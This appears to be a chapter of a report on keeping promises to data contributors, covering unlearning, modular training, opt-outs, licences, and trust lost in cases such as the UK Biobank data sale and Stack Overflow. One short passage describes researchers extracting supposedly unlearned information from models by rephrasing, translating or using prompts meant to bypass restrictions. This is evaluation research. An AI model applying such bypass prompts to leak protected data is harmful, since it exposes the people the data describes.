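A speaker may let a model learn from recordings of her dialect on condition that the model never writes in it. Other contributors may be told that they can withdraw later, that police forces won't get their photographs, or that they will be paid when their work is used. They all depend on someone to keep these promises after they have handed over their data. Stewards usually make such promises about a collection, but their power over the collection doesn't automatically extend to a model trained on it, which may belong to someone else.

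### One deletion request

The Stack is a very large public collection of source code for training models. BigCode, a collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built the first versions. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on Hugging Face's website, arborelia describes trying to get some code removed from The Stack. A removal request like this has to reach four places.

Keeping a promise to remove data starts with the steward's own copy. BigCode's checking tool reported that the code was gone from version 2.1, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained it.

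Data is harder to remove from copies that other people hold. The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice, reports that The Stack had been downloaded 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. The people who downloaded it had all agreed to update to the newest usable version, but anyone who ignores that rule keeps the removed code. Programmers also copy openly licensed code into their own projects. *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that an opt-out covers only the projects a person names, so these copies stay in the dataset.

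According to arborelia, BigCode trained its StarCoder2 model on version 2.0.1 of the collection. Deleting code from a later version does not change that model.

Finally, other developers may have trained models on StarCoder2's answers. Liu and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits, in their case political leanings, even from answers about mathematics. A search of the student's training data for arborelia's code might find nothing, even though the code helped shape the teacher.

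### What it takes to remove data from a model

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) gives a precise test of unlearning, the removal of data's influence from a trained model. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model is indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same corpus without that data. By this test, a model that refuses to discuss Ingrid's letters has not unlearned them, because a model never trained on them would have no reason to refuse.

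Retraining from scratch passes the test by definition, but it is so expensive that no developer will do it to remove one person's letters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) puts the electricity for pretraining the first version of the Swiss model Apertus at roughly 5 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply 1,250 homes for a year at 4,000 kilowatt-hours each.

A developer could more plausibly promise to leave the letters out of its next model, but new versions often start from old ones. Training for Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, started from the weights (the internal numbers) of version 1.0. When a website owner objects, the developers also exclude older copies of her pages from the training data. But if she objected only after version 1.0 was trained on those pages, version 1.5 still inherits whatever version 1.0 learned from them. The developer would therefore have to promise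 to leave the letters out of the next model it trains from scratch.

Sharding reduces the retraining needed when a contributor withdraws. The developer splits the corpus into, say, 20 parts (shards), trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If Ingrid withdraws, only the model for her shard needs retraining, and the developer can restart from a checkpoint saved just before it reached her letters. The savings shrink as requests accumulate, since 20 people withdrawing at random would affect about 13 of the 20 shards. Another drawback is that each model learns from only a twentieth of the corpus. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that the method removes data exactly but costs too much for large language models.

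Most research therefore tries to alter the finished model, which is called approximate unlearning. In one common method, the developer trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, while continuing ordinary training on other text to protect its abilities. The formal version uses two small numbers, ε and δ, to limit how far the result may differ from retraining without that text. The probability of any outcome may be at most e^ε times its probability under retraining, plus δ, and the same holds in reverse. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome could be more than about 11% likelier than under retraining.

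Researchers usually test whether a language model has unlearned information by trying to extract it, and they often succeed. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) reports that analyses found traces of the Harry Potter books in a model after an early attempt to remove them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews more recent tests, in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing a question, translating it into another language or adding a prompt meant to bypass the model's restrictions.

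Approximate unlearning may still be worth doing. If it stops a chatbot from giving out someone's address in reply to an ordinary question, that person is safer. But a steward shouldn't call it deletion, partly because nobody can easily check whether the data's influence is gone. In tests, researchers train a model on facts about invented authors, remove some of those facts, and compare the result with a model that never learned the removed facts. A developer with one large model has no second model to compare it with, because making one would require the retraining it wanted to avoid.

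Unlearning also conflicts with a promise to destroy everything immediately. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that the developer must first identify the data to be forgotten. If the archive shreds Ingrid's letters and deletes the scans on the day she withdraws, it can't show the developer what to remove.

### A separate module for each owner

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, take a different approach and decide before training which part of a model each dataset can change.

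They first train an ordinary model on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes it, and adds a module that it trains on its own data, which never leave its computers. The owner also trains a short list of numbers describing the kind of text its module handles. When the modules are put together, a component called a router compares each token with these descriptions and sends it to the best-matching modules. At each layer, their combined output is

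y = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ(x)

where x is the token's current representation, Mᵢ(x) is what module i makes of it, and wᵢ is the weight the router gives that module. Nothing else in the model has learned from owner i's data, so deleting module i and its description removes the data's influence completely. This takes no further training.

Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven simulated owners, whose data included news, mathematics and Reddit posts. The full model averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news module, the model wrote worse news stories but did about as well on unrelated tasks.

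Keeping the data separate during training can lower a model's performance. In a smaller comparison with four modules, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together scored 51.5. However, the jointly trained model used about twice as much computing, and it scored 46.3 when limited to the same amount as FlexOlmo.

This is the most convincing form of withdrawal so far, but only a dataset's owner can use it, not the individual people whose data it contains. If Ingrid left, the archive would have to retrain its module without her letters. In Shi and colleagues' design, that retraining takes 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needed, so the archive might do it once a year but not after every request. The archive might also have too little text for a module of its own. If it held 100,000 letters of 500 words each, it would have 50 million words, roughly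 a thousandth of what each owner trained on.

The guarantee also depends on who holds the model. Shi and colleagues released theirs for download, and anyone who has a copy can keep using a module after its owner withdraws.

### How many people opted out

BigCode let programmers look up their code and ask for its removal. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that a tool checked each request automatically by matching the person's username on GitHub, the site where most of the code came from. BigCode kept a record of accepted requests so that the code would not return in future versions.

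Few people asked at first to have their code removed. *SantaCoder* (2023) reports nine requests by the first deadline, 31 October 2022, covering 299 projects. BigCode had already excluded 161 of these because they lacked a suitable licence, and it removed the other 138. Before training StarCoder2, it set a new deadline of 20 November 2023 and then removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 users and organisations, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). These projects contained 22,066 files, or about one file in 30,000.

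As with other opt-out schemes, a low number of opt-outs doesn't mean that programmers approved. BigCode used X to announce the StarCoder2 training run, so programmers could easily have missed it. Some who opted out said they did so because BigCode should have asked first.

People who work on shared projects may not be able to opt out. In the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to NixOS, a free operating system, wanted its code removed but had no authority to ask on the organisation's behalf. Another contributor was happy for models to learn from his work because that would make them better at helping NixOS users, and he offered to put the question to the project's steering committee. A third person doubted that removal would achieve much, since companies had probably trained on the code already.

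Version 3 of The Stack, which Hugging Face built from a new copy of GitHub, still lets people opt out. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that removals take effect in later releases, so the first release again includes code from people who haven't yet heard of it. The dataset also keeps files with no detected licence, although the public has no right to reuse them.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) handle objections website by website. For version 1.0, they checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English sites that supplied the most text. If a site blocked any of the main AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from every earlier crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

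This rule is unusually generous to site owners, because most developers who respect robots.txt apply it only from the date of the crawl. It still treats the lack of an opt-out as permission, and pages from sites that had disappeared stayed in the training data. It also doesn't help Sabrina, the reluctant moderator, who can't edit her platform's robots.txt.

The lack of recorded preferences is a bigger problem for images. Xu and colleagues calculated that keeping only images from sites in their robots.txt database would have removed about 96% of one large collection. They instead removed only images from sites known to object, about 2% of the collection. Most of the images therefore stayed in without any record of what the site owners wanted.

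Some owners object through signals other than robots.txt. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body, IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques to publishers, including plain-language statements and firewalls. A developer who reads only robots.txt will miss some of them.

### Whom a licence binds

Limits on use normally depend on a licence or contract, which binds whoever accepts it. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* requires anyone who shares the collection to pass on its terms. But a user who gets a copy without the terms has not agreed to them, and the same is true of Common Voice's download rules.

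Copyright can still bind that user, but only where the law requires permission for training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court called training on copyrighted works "quintessentially transformative", as quoted in the NixOS thread. Other courts may disagree, but where they follow this ruling, a developer who got a text lawfully could ignore the training conditions in the text's copyright licence, though not those in a contract the developer had signed.

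The terms also have to carry over from the data to the model. Anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 from its official page must accept an acceptable use policy, and the page records their acceptance. But the model's Apache 2.0 licence lets people pass on copies, so a later user may never see the policy.

A steward can't enforce even a binding licence if it can't detect a breach. To test how often models reproduce their training data, Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether any of ten continuations nearly matched the original.

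| Model | Documents reproduced |
|---|---|
| Never trained on these documents | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained on them | 1.6% |

Suppose the archive suspects a company of training on Ingrid's letters without permission. At rates like these, the test would miss any particular letter more than 98% of the time.

The archive could improve its chances of proving unauthorised training by planting invented passages that nobody would write by accident. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put such passages in their own corpus to study memorisation, but they also trained Apertus to skip about 2% of tokens when learning to predict text, which makes exact sequences hard to learn. Apertus rarely reproduced even passages that appeared 128 times in its training data. This technique protects Ingrid from a chatbot that quotes her letters, but it would also make unauthorised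 training on them harder to prove.

Regulators have more power than a steward. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company it accused of misleading users, to delete face-recognition models built with their photographs. The case was based on what the company had told its customers, not on a data licence. A steward who wants a similar remedy should write into the contract that a developer who breaks the terms must delete the model as well as the data.

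### Tracing an answer to its sources

Paying or crediting people each time a model uses their work would require knowing which work it used. BigCode built a search tool that compares StarCoder's output with its training data. A match shows that the same code was in the training data, which helps a programmer credit its author. It doesn't show that the model produced the code because of that file, since common code appears in many places. The matching file may also belong to someone who copied the code from its author. If the author has opted out, the tool can't find the original.

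Finding no match proves even less. A model can learn a technique from one program and use it in another without repeating a line.

Other methods estimate how an answer would differ if a document had been left out of training. This comes closer to what people mean by "use". But for most single documents, the true effect on a large model is close to zero, and checking an estimate would again require retraining.

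Tracing is more practical for whole datasets in a design like FlexOlmo's. Seven modules can be switched on or off in 128 combinations, and a developer could test all of them without further training. That would remove one of the main obstacles to dividing money by the Shapley value, at least between owners. The developer would still have to convert test scores into earnings.

### Who governs the model

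Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026) argue in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* that even perfect consent to training would settle only whether someone's work may enter a model. Other people would still decide who may use the model, adapt it, pass it on or shut it down.

Perry and colleagues' main example is a set of recordings by 15 British choirs for an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The project had a data steward and legal advice, and the choirs consented to training. But the choirs don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition. Perry and colleagues also describe TRANSFER, an artists' cooperative whose members vote every quarter on how to run their shared archive. Members can withdraw work from the archive, but not from a model trained on it.

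Perry and colleagues slightly overstate how new this is. Te Hiku Media trains its own speech models, answers to five tribes, and lets outsiders use the models only under its licence. A body close to the contributors controls the model, though the contributors don't vote on each decision.

Te Hiku can do this because it runs the service itself. A steward that runs the service can refuse a customer, change the terms or switch the model off, but it can't do any of these with a model that people have downloaded. Switching the model off also withdraws all contributors' data from use at once, provided nobody has copied the model or trained another on its answers.

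Running a model takes money and skilled staff, and Perry and colleagues warn that when this work is unpaid, it falls to whoever can afford to do it. Contributor control also suits some models better than others. An archive that supplies nearly all the data for a dictation tool has a good claim to govern it. A company is unlikely to give a vote to an archive whose letters make up a thousandth of its corpus, so that archive's best chance to set conditions is before it hands the letters over.

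### What the archive could tell Ingrid

If the archive licensed letters to developers, it could honestly make her these promises:

- "We will tell you about each planned use a month before we release your letters. If you say no in that time, the developer won't get them from us."
- "If you withdraw later, we will stop sharing your letters and tell every licensed developer to delete its copies. We can't be sure of reaching copies that someone has passed on."
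- "A model that has already learned from your letters will keep what it learned. Our contracts require developers to leave them out of the next model they train from scratch, and to stop using the old one by a fixed date."
- "We will keep a sealed copy only for as long as a developer needs it to carry out your request, and then destroy it."
- "We will publish the name of every developer with a licence, what it may do, and any breach we discover. We probably won't discover them all."
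- "We will credit you in the description of the collection if you wish, but we can't tell you which of a model's answers owe something to you."
- "We will pay you a fixed sum when you give us the letters, and a share of our licence income under a published formula. We can't pay you by the answer."

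## What has destroyed trust

UK Biobank's contracts with researchers contained firmer promises than the archive could make to Ingrid. Institutions agreed to keep participants' data secure, not to share it with anyone else, and to delete it when a project ended. The data still appeared on a Chinese shopping site in April 2026.

UK Biobank investigated and published its findings, so we know in unusual detail what participants had been told, what happened instead, how they found out, how many left and how the steward responded. The same questions apply to other projects that angered their contributors, including some whose contributors stayed.

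### Health records for sale

On 14 April, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. According to the Oversight Committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June, staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or results that anyone could already download. Three appeared to offer individual records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants.

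The data came from projects that UK Biobank had approved, but at two hospitals the culprits were apparently people it had never vetted. A postgraduate at one and a temporary employee at the other had each used a colleague's account. The third listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot matched data supplied to one Chinese hospital, but the dataset on offer matched data supplied to another. UK Biobank had little chance to check the explanations it received, which came mainly from the institutions themselves.

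Until 2024, approved researchers could download data. UK Biobank then moved most research onto an online platform, where researchers could analyse the records but were supposed to take away only their results. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but had no check for participants' records in files labelled as results. UK Biobank believes the sellers altered the data and exported them as results.

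UK Biobank followed the Five Safes, a British framework that covers safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. It took "safe outputs" to mean reviewing what researchers published, which couldn't catch a file that someone put up for sale. It knew about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and the NHS to keep family doctors' records off the platform until there was a system for checking exports, but it left the data already there without one.

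Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank was told that nobody had bought anything. But UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract from one seller, so at least one of the offers was real.

How much harm a buyer could have done is disputed. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, UK Biobank's chief executive assured participants that the data contained no names, addresses, dates of birth or NHS numbers. *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament the data could include month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from samples. Both statements can be true, but Murray's gives a better idea of what a buyer could learn.

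*The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)*, by the campaign group medConfidential, argues that removing names protects people only from strangers. Someone who already knows a few facts about a participant could find her record and read the rest. UK Biobank replies that in 14 years it has not learned of anyone being identified without their cooperation. That is somewhat reassuring, although a person who had identified a neighbour would have no reason to report it.

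A month before the sale, UK Biobank confirmed that volunteers' data had been published online by accident (Digital Health, *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*). Researchers often have to publish their computer code, and some had uploaded participants' data along with it. On the day of the anonymous email, Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, warned that repeated leaks were making people less willing to share health data, and said that UK Biobank had played down the exposure.

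### How participants found out, and how many left

UK Biobank told the privacy regulator on 17 April and the government on 20 April. It then suggested that participants should hear at the same time as Parliament, and officials agreed. At about midday on 23 April, Murray made his statement and UK Biobank posted a message on its website. Many participants therefore learned from the news.

UK Biobank was slow to contact participants directly. It sent about 313,000 emails in batches between 28 April and 1 May, partly to avoid spam filters and partly so that its call centre could cope. It also posted 112,000 letters between 1 and 7 May, so the last people to hear directly waited at least two weeks after the statement. The Oversight Committee concluded that this delay caused more dissatisfaction than anything else.

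By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw. Of these, 158 had confirmed, nine had changed their minds after hearing more, and 109 were still undecided or hadn't replied. Most of the 158 chose "no further use", the fullest form of withdrawal. UK Biobank had tried to reach about 425,000 people, so roughly one in 2,700 had withdrawn. Even if all 109 also withdrew, it would be about one in 1,600.

That was still a noticeable increase. About 2,000 people had fully withdrawn since recruitment began in 2006, or roughly 100 a year.

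Two earlier newspaper stories give a better comparison. A story about insurance companies' use of the data led to 31 withdrawals. Another, about its use by researchers in China, led to 166, slightly more than the sale had led to by late May, even though UK Biobank had not written to every participant about either story.

As in the consent studies, low withdrawal numbers are weak evidence of how participants feel. A more sensitive measure would be the share who answer the next questionnaire or return for another scan, compared with the share before April. If far fewer took part, UK Biobank would be losing new data even though few participants had formally withdrawn.

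### Trying to get the data back

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours.
2. Be able to email or write to every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of security.
4. Review how researchers get access, including the penalties for misuse.
5. Set up an in-house team to look for misuse and leaked data.
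6. Have researchers delete the data they have downloaded, and audit whether they did.
7. Stop participants' records from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research into how easily someone could identify participants.
9. Reconsider how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The committee also worried about AI models trained on individual records, because it saw a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt them into reproducing those records. A check for outgoing tables of patient data might miss a model that contains the same information in its weights.

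The sixth recommendation is probably the hardest to carry out. Before August 2024, about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and around 700 have not confirmed that they deleted theirs after their contracts ended. Moran (2026), in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach*, describes the effort as a recall, but UK Biobank has to rely on assurances and occasional audits to know whether the data has been deleted.

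UK Biobank does have one strong incentive to offer. Under the reopening plan in *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, researchers regain access to the platform only if they and their institutions have confirmed that data from finished projects has been deleted. This gives a university with twenty active projects good reason to track down an old hard drive, but much less reason to a university that has moved on to other research.

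The platform closed on 23 April, and UK Biobank at first told more than 28,000 researchers to expect it back in early May. Some missed thesis or conference deadlines. By the summer, Collins planned to reopen it in phases from September (*UKB-RAP*, 2026). Researchers would not be able to download results at first. Limited manual checking would start later in the year, and automatic checking by early 2027. Collins also extended all projects by six months.

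The platform was still closed at the end of September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had approved it and that UK Biobank was waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control national health data, as reported in Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening".

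UK Biobank's ethics approval was due for review in April, the month of the incident, but it had asked for and received a six-month extension. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) announced an investigation into whether there had been a serious breach of that approval. In July the government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), new guidance on who may use such data and how.

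### Records used in ways people had not expected

UK Biobank's participants had at least volunteered for research. Other disputes began when people learned that someone was using, or planning to use, their samples or records for a purpose they hadn't known about.

| Case | What people had been told | What happened | How it came out | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havasupai blood samples, Arizona, from 1990 | Members understood that the research was about diabetes | Scientists also studied schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration | A member attended a doctoral presentation at Arizona State University in 2003 | The tribe barred the university's researchers |
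| care.data, England, 2013–2016 | A leaflet went to households, but many people didn't remember it | The NHS planned to copy family doctors' records into a central database | Doctors, campaigners and the press raised it | More than a million patients opted out |
| GP data plan, England, 2021 | Patients had about six weeks' notice, mostly online | The NHS planned a new collection of family doctors' records | Campaigners and the press publicised the deadline | Nearly 1.3 million opted out in June alone |
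| National health database, Iceland, 1998–2003 | A law presumed consent unless people objected | The company deCODE genetics was to run it under an exclusive licence | The country debated it before it was built | About 20,000 people opted out |
| Foresight, England, 2025 | Family doctors' records were collected for pandemic research | Researchers trained an AI model on the records of 57 million people | A press release and news coverage | Nobody could leave the model |

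The Havasupai, the Arizona people whose experience is often cited in support of group authority over data, had signed consent forms. The form described research into "behavioral/medical disorders", which could literally cover schizophrenia, but members remembered conversations about diabetes, which affected many of their families. They had particular reasons to object to the other studies, since research into inbreeding could stigmatise them and research into migration contradicted their own account of their origins in the Grand Canyon.

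The tribe sued, and the university settled in 2010. It paid $700,000 to 41 members and returned the remaining blood. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the form had permitted the research.

England's care.data programme didn't ask patients for consent to share their records. A leaflet was supposed to give them a fair chance to object, but fewer than a third of adults in a BBC poll remembered receiving it. The NHS postponed the programme, tried pilots and closed it in 2016. By then about one patient in fifty had asked for their records not to be passed on. For a long time the NHS had not acted on hundreds of thousands of these requests, because it hadn't worked out how to do so without affecting people's care.

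The 2021 plan repeated much of this. When opt-outs surged, ministers first moved the start date from July to September and then dropped it. They promised not to begin until patients could have their data deleted, researchers had a secure place to work, and the NHS had run a proper information campaign. The surge left about three million people opted out nationally. Few opted back in after the plan was shelved, and the total was still above three million two years later.

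Iceland had the highest rate of objection, at about 7% of the population. In 2003 its Supreme Court ruled that a woman could keep her late father's records out of the database, partly because removing his name would not reliably hide who he was. Nobody ever built the database. deCODE meanwhile recruited volunteers for its genetic research by asking each of them, and eventually more than half of the country's adults took part.

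The Icelandic case suggests that a scandal need not ruin a project. deCODE failed to get everyone's medical records by presuming consent, but later obtained DNA from most adults by asking for it. The later request was for particular studies rather than a national database, and Icelanders had had years to become familiar with the company. Still, many were willing to contribute to its research when it left the decision to them.

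Foresight is the closest of these cases to training a language model. It is an AI model meant to predict what will happen to a patient next, roughly as a language model predicts the next word. Doctors' representatives objected that they hadn't known records collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train it, and the NHS paused the project.

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) accuses the project of breaking the rules and working around patients' choices. It also asks what the public claims of success were based on, since the researchers had not asked for any results to be checked and released before the pause. This is one side of the dispute, but the question is reasonable.

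The group also proposes that researchers do such work by building and testing a model inside the secure environment and taking out only what they learn, for example that a drug helps one group of patients more than another. The model, which might contain patients' data in a form that nobody can inspect, would stay inside. This would be safer than releasing the model, but it wouldn't satisfy a patient who objects to any use of her records for AI.

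### Volunteers who turned against a platform

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free. In May 2024 it agreed to supply OpenAI with data through a paid service. In the announcement, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, described a collection of more than 59 million questions and answers and promised "socially responsible AI".

Some Stack Overflow users began to delete or deface the answers they had written. They complained that nobody had asked for their consent, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. Stack Overflow restored the posts and suspended users. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) describes one user who reported a seven-day ban after changing his highest-rated answers. Moderators said that posts were part of a collective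 work and that users could delete them only in exceptional cases.

There is a decent argument for that rule. A programmer with a broken website may depend on an answer from 2013, and other people may have corrected it since. Removing it would hurt them much more than it would hurt OpenAI, which could already have a copy. But the platform applied the rule while users were complaining that they had no say, and suspending them confirmed their complaint.

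Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the users who deleted answers or left, and one can't be inferred from overall activity. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with similar forums where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. That fall came a year before the deal, as many programmers started to ask a chatbot instead, so a further fall after May 2024 would not show that the deal had driven people away.

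A cleaner test would be to follow people who answered questions regularly before the deal, and compare those who publicly objected with equally active people who didn't, to see whether the objectors' answers declined faster. This would still miss anyone who left without saying anything.

iNaturalist faced a similar revolt in June 2025. It is a non-profit platform where people post photographs of plants and animals, and others identify the species. It announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's charitable arm to build tools that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Scientific American reported that the news "did not go over well" with users, and raised the technology's environmental cost among the concerns.

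iNaturalist had trained its own species-recognition software on members' photographs for years, and most users seem to have accepted this. The software was familiar and helped them identify what they had photographed. The grant brought in a technology many of them disliked and a company many distrusted. A lack of consent to machine learning in general therefore doesn't explain the anger very well.

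iNaturalist had more than 3.7 million users at the time, and about 430,000 of them helped to identify species. A count of departures would need to separate these identifiers from other users. Suppose the work were as unevenly divided as on Zooniverse, where the busiest tenth of volunteers did 79% of it. If 430 typical members of that busiest tenth left, iNaturalist would lose about 0.8% of its identifications. If 430 of the other identifiers left, it would lose about 0.02%. Even a loss of one identifier in a thousand could include a whole group of beetle experts.

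### Was consent missing, or did someone exceed it?

Nobody asked people whether their data could be used for care.data, the 2021 plan or the Icelandic database, which may partly explain these disputes. But organisations often use data without asking, and usually no dispute follows. The NHS had made hospital records available for research without individual consent for decades before care.data, with little protest until newspapers reported in 2014 that insurance specialists had obtained some of them.

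Another explanation is that people did consent, but someone then went beyond what they had agreed to. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that the main problem in the UK Biobank incident was that data moved outside approved research. They do not see data sharing, companies or foreign partners as problems in themselves.

This correctly identifies the rule that was broken, but it doesn't fully explain the withdrawals. UK Biobank's consent covered researchers in universities and companies, in Britain and abroad. When newspapers reported that researchers in China were using the data, 166 people withdrew, although they had apparently agreed to such use. Fewer people, 158 by late May, withdrew over a sale that nobody had agreed to. The second number might have been higher if the people most worried about China had not already left after the first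 story. Even so, valid consent on paper did not stop some participants from leaving.

The Havasupai case is similar. Lawyers could argue about whether "behavioral/medical disorders" included schizophrenia, but the tribe's members compared the research with what they thought they had been helping with.

People seem to react when their data is used in a way that differs sharply from what they had pictured, even if the consent form permitted it. Deep broad consent would reduce that difference but couldn't remove it, because nobody in 2010 could have pictured Foresight.

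### Which causes stand up

Unexpected commercial use is the most familiar complaint, but the evidence that it destroys trust is mixed. UK Biobank told volunteers from the start that companies could profit from the research, and the insurance story led to only 31 withdrawals. iNaturalist's users were angry about a company that was giving the platform money. Which company is involved and what people expect it to do may matter more than whether anyone profits.

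Changed terms cause trouble only if people notice them. UK Biobank closed its independent ethics council in 2017 without asking participants, and no wave of withdrawals followed. Stack Overflow's users, by contrast, heard about the OpenAI deal at once. A steward that changes its terms quietly will probably avoid trouble in the short run, but someone else may tell the contributors later, as happened to the Havasupai.

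The number of people who opt out also depends on how many know they are included. After a loud public debate in Iceland about its database, 7% of people opted out. Nobody counted any departures from Foresight, which most patients had never heard of. A low number of objections is therefore better evidence of acceptance when the steward has told everyone. UK Biobank's 158 withdrawals followed hundreds of thousands of personal letters and emails, so they mean more than the same number would after a notice on a website.

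Leaked data was the main cause of lost trust only at UK Biobank, where most participants stayed. They may have seen themselves and the biobank as victims of the same wrongdoers. They might be less forgiving next time, because UK Biobank has now told them it moved too slowly.

The lack of a way out seems to change how people protest. Some Stack Overflow users vandalised their answers because they couldn't withdraw them, whereas UK Biobank's participants could withdraw by email. But when participants withdrew, the platform didn't automatically remove them from projects already under way. According to UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, researchers got a voluntary tool for this in October 2025, and the platform's operator was to begin enforcing removals only on 1 April 2026, two weeks before the anonymous email.

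All these causes come from a handful of cases that became famous because people were angry. Most projects with commercial partners, vague forms or slow communication never make the news, and nobody has compared them with the famous cases. Some patients at the hospital in Lausanne, for example, misunderstood their broad consent, but very few revoked it. The same misunderstandings might have caused a scandal if a journalist had found a use that patients disliked.

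### What seems to repair it

UK Biobank's main fix has been a technical one, ending data downloads. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called this the most important change, because the old system had relied on trusting researchers. Ending downloads should make another sale of the data much less likely, but it doesn't address the objections of participants who left over approved research in China or use by insurers, since those researchers could still work on the platform.

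Apologies and explanations may help too. Collins (2026) wrote to participants again in June, apologised "unreservedly" and invited them to webinars. The Oversight Committee reported that the tone of participants' messages improved after they heard from UK Biobank directly. This is the biobank's own reading of its correspondence, and the tone could also have improved because the people who write first are often the angriest. Only nine of the 276 who asked to leave are known to have changed their minds.

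Inoue and Viberg Johansson want oversight to continue after researchers get access, with someone at each institution answerable for what happens to the data. They would add this to the existing reviews. It would address the failure in April, when hospitals learned from UK Biobank that other people were using their researchers' accounts. It would also cost money, and small institutions might stop applying for access.

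Changing who decides has restored trust better than reassurance has, although the evidence is thin. deCODE recovered by asking volunteers one at a time. The Havasupai got their blood back, and this ended the unwanted research on it, which an apology could not have done. In England, ministers postponed the 2021 plan but left patients' choices as they were, and most people who had opted out stayed opted out. They may still distrust the NHS with their data, or they may have forgotten that they opted out, as many people who never did have forgotten that they could.

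UK Biobank could test one part of this with data it already has. It emailed about 90,000 participants on 28 and 29 April and another 98,000 on 1 May. If it chose the batches roughly at random, it could compare how many people in each later withdrew or skipped the next questionnaire. Withdrawals are so rare that only a large effect, such as a doubling, would be detectable, but the questionnaires could reveal a much smaller one. A difference would support the committee's view that the delay caused the damage, though a gap of two or three days may be too short to matter to people who had already seen the news.
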